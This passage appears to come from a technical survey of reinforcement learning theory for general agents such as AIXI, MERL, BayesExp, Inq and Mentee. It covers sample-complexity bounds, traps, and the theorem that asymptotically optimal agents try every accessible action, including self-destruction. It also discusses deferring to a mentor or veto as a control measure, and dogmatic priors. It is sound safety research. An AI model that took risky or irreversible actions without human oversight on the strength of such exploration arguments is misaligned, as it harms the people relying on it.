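Lattimore and Hutter also raised the lower bound, to the order of N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) × log(N/δ), so that it differs from the upper bound only by the factor log(1/(ε(1 − γ))). They used a problem that changes over time, because in ordinary bandits a known algorithm finds a good arm without the extra factor of log N. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other is a gamble that is slightly worse at first and becomes slightly better at one of N possible dates, depending on the environment. The agent learns nothing from the safe action, so it has to test the gamble again after every possible date. It has to reach the right conclusion every time, which makes each test longer by a factor that grows with log N. If the change comes at the last date, all the earlier tests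 were mistakes.

The version of BayesExp in Lattimore's thesis is instead designed for weak asymptotic optimality in countable classes, where a uniform bound is generally unattainable. It never drops a model, and it uses expected information gain to measure how much there is to learn. If some policy's expected information gain over an effective horizon exceeds a tolerance εₜ, the agent follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action. The tolerance shrinks towards zero, so the agent explores for smaller and smaller gains.

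The share of time the agent spends on this exploration tends to zero. If the prior's entropy is 10 bits, the agent can expect to gain at most 10 bits of information in total, so on average it starts no more than 10/εₜ exploration phases by step t. With a discount of 0.99 and εₜ = 1/√t, exploring takes at most about 11% of the first 10¹⁰ steps and 1.4% of the first 10¹². These are averages over the agent's prior, and the figures can be much higher in an environment to which the prior gives little weight.

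### A worked case

Suppose there are 10 models, the accuracy is 0.1, the discount is 0.9 and the failure probability is 0.05. Since values run from 0 to 10, this accuracy is 1% of the scale. The 2014 theorem has explicit constants:

416Nd / (ε²(1 − γ)²) × ln(4N/δ²)

Here d is about 67 and the logarithm is 9.68, so the bound is about 2.7 × 10¹⁰ steps, or about 860 years at one step per second. The constants for MERL give a bound of about 4 × 10¹⁵ steps, which is about 150,000 times as large.

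The figure of 27 billion is an upper limit for the worst case, and most of it comes from the proof technique. Only 16 of the 416 in the formula is for exploration, which accounts for about a billion steps. The other 400 covers steps at which the agent is exploiting but may be about to explore. Lattimore and Hutter say that a more careful choice of constants would reduce the 416 to about 200. The lower bound contains a constant that they do not specify, so a designer cannot use it to work out how much of the 27 billion is unavoidable.

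The algorithm does not use the constant 416, so it can learn much faster than the bound suggests if the models are easy to tell apart. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for a set of slot machines and an agent that cares only about the next reward. Suppose there are ten machines, and in each model a different one pays out half the time while the others pay out 10% of the time. With the same accuracy and failure probability as before, the general bound allows about 4 million mistakes, but their bound for this case allows fewer than 1,900.

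For a designer, the main limitation is that an agent that runs for fewer than 27 billion steps could fall short at every step without contradicting the theorem. The mistakes need not come early, and a shortfall of 0.11 counts the same as one of 10. As with the asymptotic standards, nothing the agent does inside a trap counts as a mistake. The guarantee holds only if the true environment is one of the ten models.

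The formula is more useful for showing which factors raise the bound. Doubling the number of models multiplies it by about 2.1, and halving ε multiplies it by 4.4. Raising the discount to 0.99 while keeping the accuracy at 1% of the scale multiplies it by about 10, because the horizon is ten times as long. Making the models more complicated doesn't raise the bound, although it may greatly increase computing time. Even if each prediction were instant, the time MERL needs to plan would grow exponentially with the horizon.

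### Optimistic agents

MERL and BayesExp choose what to explore by how much the models disagree, regardless of the possible reward. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) proposed an agent with no exploration phases. It picks the remaining model with the highest achievable value and follows the best policy for that model. In a deterministic environment, it keeps to this model until an observation contradicts it.

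The bound for deterministic environments is easy to prove. Until the model is contradicted, the agent receives the rewards the model predicted. These are at least as much as any policy could earn in the true environment, because the true environment was among the candidates. So the agent can fall short by more than ε only during the last ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ) steps or so before a contradiction. Each contradiction removes at least one model, so there can be at most N − 1 contradictions. In the worked case, this gives 9 × 46, or about 414 mistakes. Most of the difference from 27 billion is due to randomness, because a random model has to be tested many times instead of being refuted by one wrong prediction.

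For random environments, the 2012 paper proves only an asymptotic result. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, combined optimism with MERL's test for dropping models and proved a similar bound for γ = 0, where the agent maximizes only the next reward. They conjecture that the bound also holds for agents that look further ahead.

They also call pure exploration irrational. In their example, one option is worth between 0 and 0.3, another is certain to be worth 0.9, and MERL tries the first because its value is less certain. The example seems unfair to MERL as Lattimore and colleagues define it, because their MERL only considers policies that are optimal in some remaining model, and the first option is not optimal in any of them. BayesExp has the same restriction. But the objection holds when the options are closer in value.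 If one is worth between 0 and 0.75 and the other between 0.7 and 0.8, MERL may try the first because its range is wider, while an optimistic agent tries the second.

### Models that share structure

All these bounds grow at least in proportion to the number of models, which can be enormous even for a simple problem. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 10²⁰ ways to assign a next state to each of the 20 pairs of state and action. Yet an agent that can reach every state needs to try each pair only once. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that for finite Markov decision processes, their bound grows exponentially with the number of states, when the true dependence is at most quadratic. The bound is too large because it counts models one by one, while what the agent learns about one state rules out a large part of the class at once. The four-state example shows that the dependence on N is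 unavoidable in general, but only because its environments share little that the agent could use.

Sunehag and Hutter deal with this by building environments out of "laws", each of which predicts only some features of the next observation. Suppose an observation consists of 20 binary features that never change. There are 2²⁰ such environments, or just over a million, but 40 laws are enough to describe them all, one for each possible value of each feature. An optimistic agent can drop a law as soon as it fails, along with every environment that relies on it. At most 20 laws can fail, so with the accuracy and discount of the worked case, the bound is about 920 mistakes, compared with 48 million when counting environments.

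Their proof covers deterministic laws, and the laws that make up an environment must never contradict one another. Any class of environments can be described this way, if necessary with a separate law for each environment, but then the bound is no better than before.

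## What the limits mean for the safety of general agents

An agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal under both asymptotic optimality and sample complexity. Lattimore and Hutter, who called the trap a "hell" state, conceded this in 2011 and thought it was probably unavoidable for any learning algorithm that might encounter such a trap.

Judging agents by how many mistakes they make can even favour entering a trap. Suppose at each of the first 1,000 steps, one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, chosen by a coin flip the agent cannot see. After that, both buttons give 1 forever. A third button leads to a trap where every reward is 0. An agent that guesses between the first two buttons makes at least 500 mistakes on average. An agent that presses the third button at once makes only one, because from then on no policy could do better. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledged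 this problem in 2013, though they considered such environment classes unrealistic. They said their own algorithm, MERL, would not behave this way, and they attributed the problem to the criterion of counting mistakes.

### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) used the 2011 definitions to prove a more worrying result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. If an agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then any event that stays within its reach will eventually happen, including its own destruction.

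The theorem requires one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven: the agent's value does not approach 1, the maximum. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as it doesn't do so nearly all the time.

An event is "accessible infinitely often" if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a fixed computable plan would cause the event in a fixed number of steps, with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise the event "becomes inaccessible". The theorem is that if an agent is strongly optimal, every event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

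To see why, suppose the agent often passes a lever. Each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent and otherwise does nothing. Suppose the agent pulls it three times and then never again. A second environment is identical except that the fourth pull brings a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. This environment is computable if the true one is, and the agent sees the same history in both. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's value eventually stays below 1 by some fixed amount. But in the second environment it could get a value of 1 whenever it passes the lever, so its shortfall there does not go to zero, which contradicts strong optimality. The agent must pull the lever a fourth time, and the same argument applies to the fifth pull and every later one.

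The proof extends to longer plans one action at a time. If an agent takes the first action of a two-action plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one action away from completing the plan. Since completing it might lead to heaven, the agent must take the second action infinitely often too, and so on for plans of any length. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

The agent's chance of surviving 500 pulls is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. This chance goes to zero as the number of pulls grows.

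The 2011 impossibility proof does not apply to Inq because Inq never permanently rules out an exploration, but the 2020 theorem applies to it for the same reason. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only dangers that are available for a share of the time that does not shrink to zero. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even if the No Heaven assumption is false. Leike and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that such an agent must try every trap in case it contains something valuable.

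### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not determine when the event will happen. If the agent pulls the lever at step t with probability 1/(100t), it is certain to be destroyed eventually, but it has about an 81% chance of surviving the first billion steps.

The proof also requires that the agent cannot rule out the environment in which the next pull leads to heaven. An agent with a short list of candidate environments might be able to rule it out and leave the lever alone. Cohen and colleagues overstate the scope of their results when they write that they apply to any agent that "cannot exclude a priori any computable environment". AIXI excludes no computable environment, but the theorem does not apply to it because it is not asymptotically optimal. No computable policy is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so the theorem does not strictly apply to any program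 a computer could run and is better read as a warning about what designers should aim for.

Cohen and colleagues leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any event. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. They also suggest defining it by whether a particular person, shown the history, would very probably say that the agent had been destroyed.

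If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent "incapacitated". They argue that a person or an autopilot that could no longer destroy itself would have lost much of its ability to act. They admit that the word doesn't fit a chess program, which never could destroy itself. It also doesn't fit an agent whose surroundings become steadily safer. Suppose the risk of a fatal accident at step t is 1/t². An agent that takes this risk at every step from step 100 onwards has only about a 1% chance of ever having the accident. Yet destruction counts as inaccessible, because the risk eventually falls below any fixed probability. So the theorem allows for agents that are both safe and capable, although it doesn't show how to build one.

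### Assuming that mistakes are recoverable

One response is to assume that the environment has no traps, as Leike and colleagues did in 2016 to bound the regret of Thompson sampling. Regret is the total undiscounted reward an agent loses over its first m steps compared with the best policy for those steps. With traps, regret can grow in proportion to m, because one early mistake may reduce the reward at every later step.

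Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if bad behaviour in the past eventually makes almost no difference. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy until step t and then acts optimally, while another acts optimally all along. In a recoverable environment, the gap between their expected values from step t onwards goes to zero as t grows. They proved that an agent's regret per step goes to zero if the environment is recoverable, the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero, the discount weights are positive and decreasing, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

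Recoverability is a stronger assumption than it sounds, especially with geometric discounting. Suppose it always takes ten steps without reward to undo the agent's past mistakes. With a discount of 0.99, those steps carry about 10% of the remaining weight however long the agent has been running, so the loss from those mistakes never shrinks toward zero. To satisfy the assumption, the environment would have to let the agent recover faster and faster.

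Leike and colleagues avoid this with a discount function from Lattimore's thesis, γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t, whose horizon grows roughly with the square root of time. Ten steps starting at step 100 then make up about 39% of the remaining weight, but ten steps starting at step one million make up only 0.5%.

This answers the 2020 theorem only if the world is recoverable. Cohen and colleagues point out that an algorithm that wrongly assumes normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse, whereas one that wrongly assumes there are no traps may fail catastrophically. A designer might instead try to make the assumption true for a while. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children, whom parents allow to risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. The hope is that by the time the protection ends, the child knows enough to recognise which unknown risks are too dangerous to take.

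### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor could be a person or an existing program that the designers trust, and it doesn't have to be good at the task.

Mentee has a prior over environments and another over the policies the mentor might be following. At each step, it calculates how much it expects to learn about both by letting the mentor act for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. When it doesn't defer, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The formula is almost the same as Inq's, but Inq follows the most informative plan it can find, however dangerous, while Mentee only considers what it would learn by watching the mentor.

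Suppose the effective horizon is bounded and Mentee's prior includes the mentor's true policy. Then, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring goes to zero and, in the long run, its value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same point. As with Inq, there is only a finite amount to learn, so Mentee eventually has almost no reason to defer. By then, it can accurately predict the results of both its own policy and the mentor's. If the mentor's policy were clearly better, its predictions would show this and it would change its behaviour.

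This guarantee does not make the agent safe. Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee could still destroy itself while exploiting, if it has wrong beliefs about situations the mentor has not shown it. The guarantee also shares the weakness that Lattimore and Hutter conceded in 2011. It compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position, so it still holds if Mentee is already in a trap, because the mentor could do no better from there.

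They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step once an agent fell in. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. The setup favoured Mentee, because only Mentee had access to someone who knew where the traps were, and a mentor who moves at random is easy to beat. Still, the experiment shows that a mentor can be useful even if it is bad at earning rewards.

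Vanessa Kosoy studied a similar kind of delegation in a narrower setting, Markov decision processes with finitely many observable states. According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret is finite. This rule would not work in a general environment, where the same history never occurs twice.

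Other researchers have proposed letting the mentor veto dangerous actions instead. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognise the danger, because it interferes less with the agent. But they argue that in a complex environment, a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when an agent attempts it.

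### Relying on the prior

A third option is to give up asymptotic optimality and let the agent's prior determine which risks are worth taking. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he could never be sure he wasn't missing out. AIXI may likewise stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues think is reasonable given their theorem.

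In one example with a discount factor of 0.9, one action always gives a reward of ½, and another gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the date never coming and 25% to it having already come. Trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so exploring is no longer worthwhile.

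The outcome depends on the prior. AIXI gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the choice of universal Turing machine. This choice matters little for prediction, because it changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee, and that a bad choice can make it behave very badly.

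Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". It is built from any computable policy, however foolish, which is called the dogma. In one possible environment, everything behaves as AIXI would ordinarily expect while the agent follows the dogma, but the reward is 0 forever once the agent deviates. The dogmatic prior puts about 99% of its weight on this environment and about 1% on AIXI's ordinary beliefs. Deviating is then worth at most about 0.01, so AIXI follows the dogma as long as the dogma's value under its ordinary beliefs is above 0.01. AIXI never learns whether deviating would really end its rewards, because both sets of beliefs make the same predictions while it obeys, and the 99% never changes. A suitable prior of this kind can bring AIXI's initial value in every environment arbitrarily close to the dogma's.

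They also constructed an "indifference prior" for an agent with a finite lifetime. Every program in the new language begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions before the environment receives them. Since every scrambling has the same weight, the agent expects the same results whatever it does, so every policy is Bayes-optimal.

Leike and Hutter built these priors to cause trouble, and they call the language behind the indifference prior unnatural, since it has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime. A reasonable designer would not choose it. But nobody has a convincing definition of a natural language for this purpose, so a milder version of the problem is harder to rule out. (Leike later extended the dogmatic prior to environment classes that do not contain the agent's own mixture of beliefs.)

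Leike and Hutter suggest repairing the problem with either optimism or BayesExp, the exploration component from chapter 5 of Lattimore's thesis. This would correct the agent's false fears, but by the 2020 theorem, an agent that explores this thoroughly will also test the justified ones. A designer who already has a safe policy could use the dogmatic prior to keep AIXI to it, but the agent would then almost never look for anything better, which is the problem Mentee is meant to solve. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) is another attempt to make an agent cautious, through pessimism about what it doesn't know.

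### Agents inside their environment

All these results assume the agent is separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think they are simulated by the game. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. In the 2020 theorem, destruction can therefore mean a loss of reward or control, but not damage to the program that chooses the actions.

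Death is ambiguous in this framework. Some of AIXI's hypotheses assign probabilities to the next observation that add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, the missing 0.1 can be read as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that this interpretation matters once an agent can have preferences over whole histories, because the designer then has to decide what a history that breaks off is worth, although Leike and Hutter had written in 2015 that nothing depended on it. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to read the missing probability as total ignorance about what happens next, and they work out how an agent could calculate expected utility on that reading.

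Almost all the guarantees also require the true environment to be in the agent's class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI doesn't meet this requirement if the world contains another AIXI. AIXI's class contains only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI itself is too hard to compute for that.

The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence that follows one set of rules. In their paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter study this agent, which they call joint AIXI, using a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane on predicting selected bits of a sequence. In some sequences where every second bit copies the one before it, Solomonoff's predictor never becomes reliably confident of the copies. Joint AIXI can therefore fail to learn an environment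 that repeats its action back to it. This failure requires an incomputable sequence of actions chosen to cause it, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets joint AIXI learn every deterministic environment.

They prefer reflective AIXI, which uses the reflective oracles that Wyeth and colleagues applied to games. Its class of environments can include ones that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and colleagues also used an oracle to construct a version of Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own future policy. It predicts what it will do later and plans only one step ahead.

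The proof that agents in unknown games approach a Nash equilibrium relies directly on the optimality of Thompson sampling, which Lattimore helped prove in 2016, so it has the same gap. An agent in a trap cannot gain by changing its policy, so a group of agents that have all fallen into traps is in equilibrium.

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all the players share one oracle, although they speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter consider its most serious limitation because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat the chance to improve itself.
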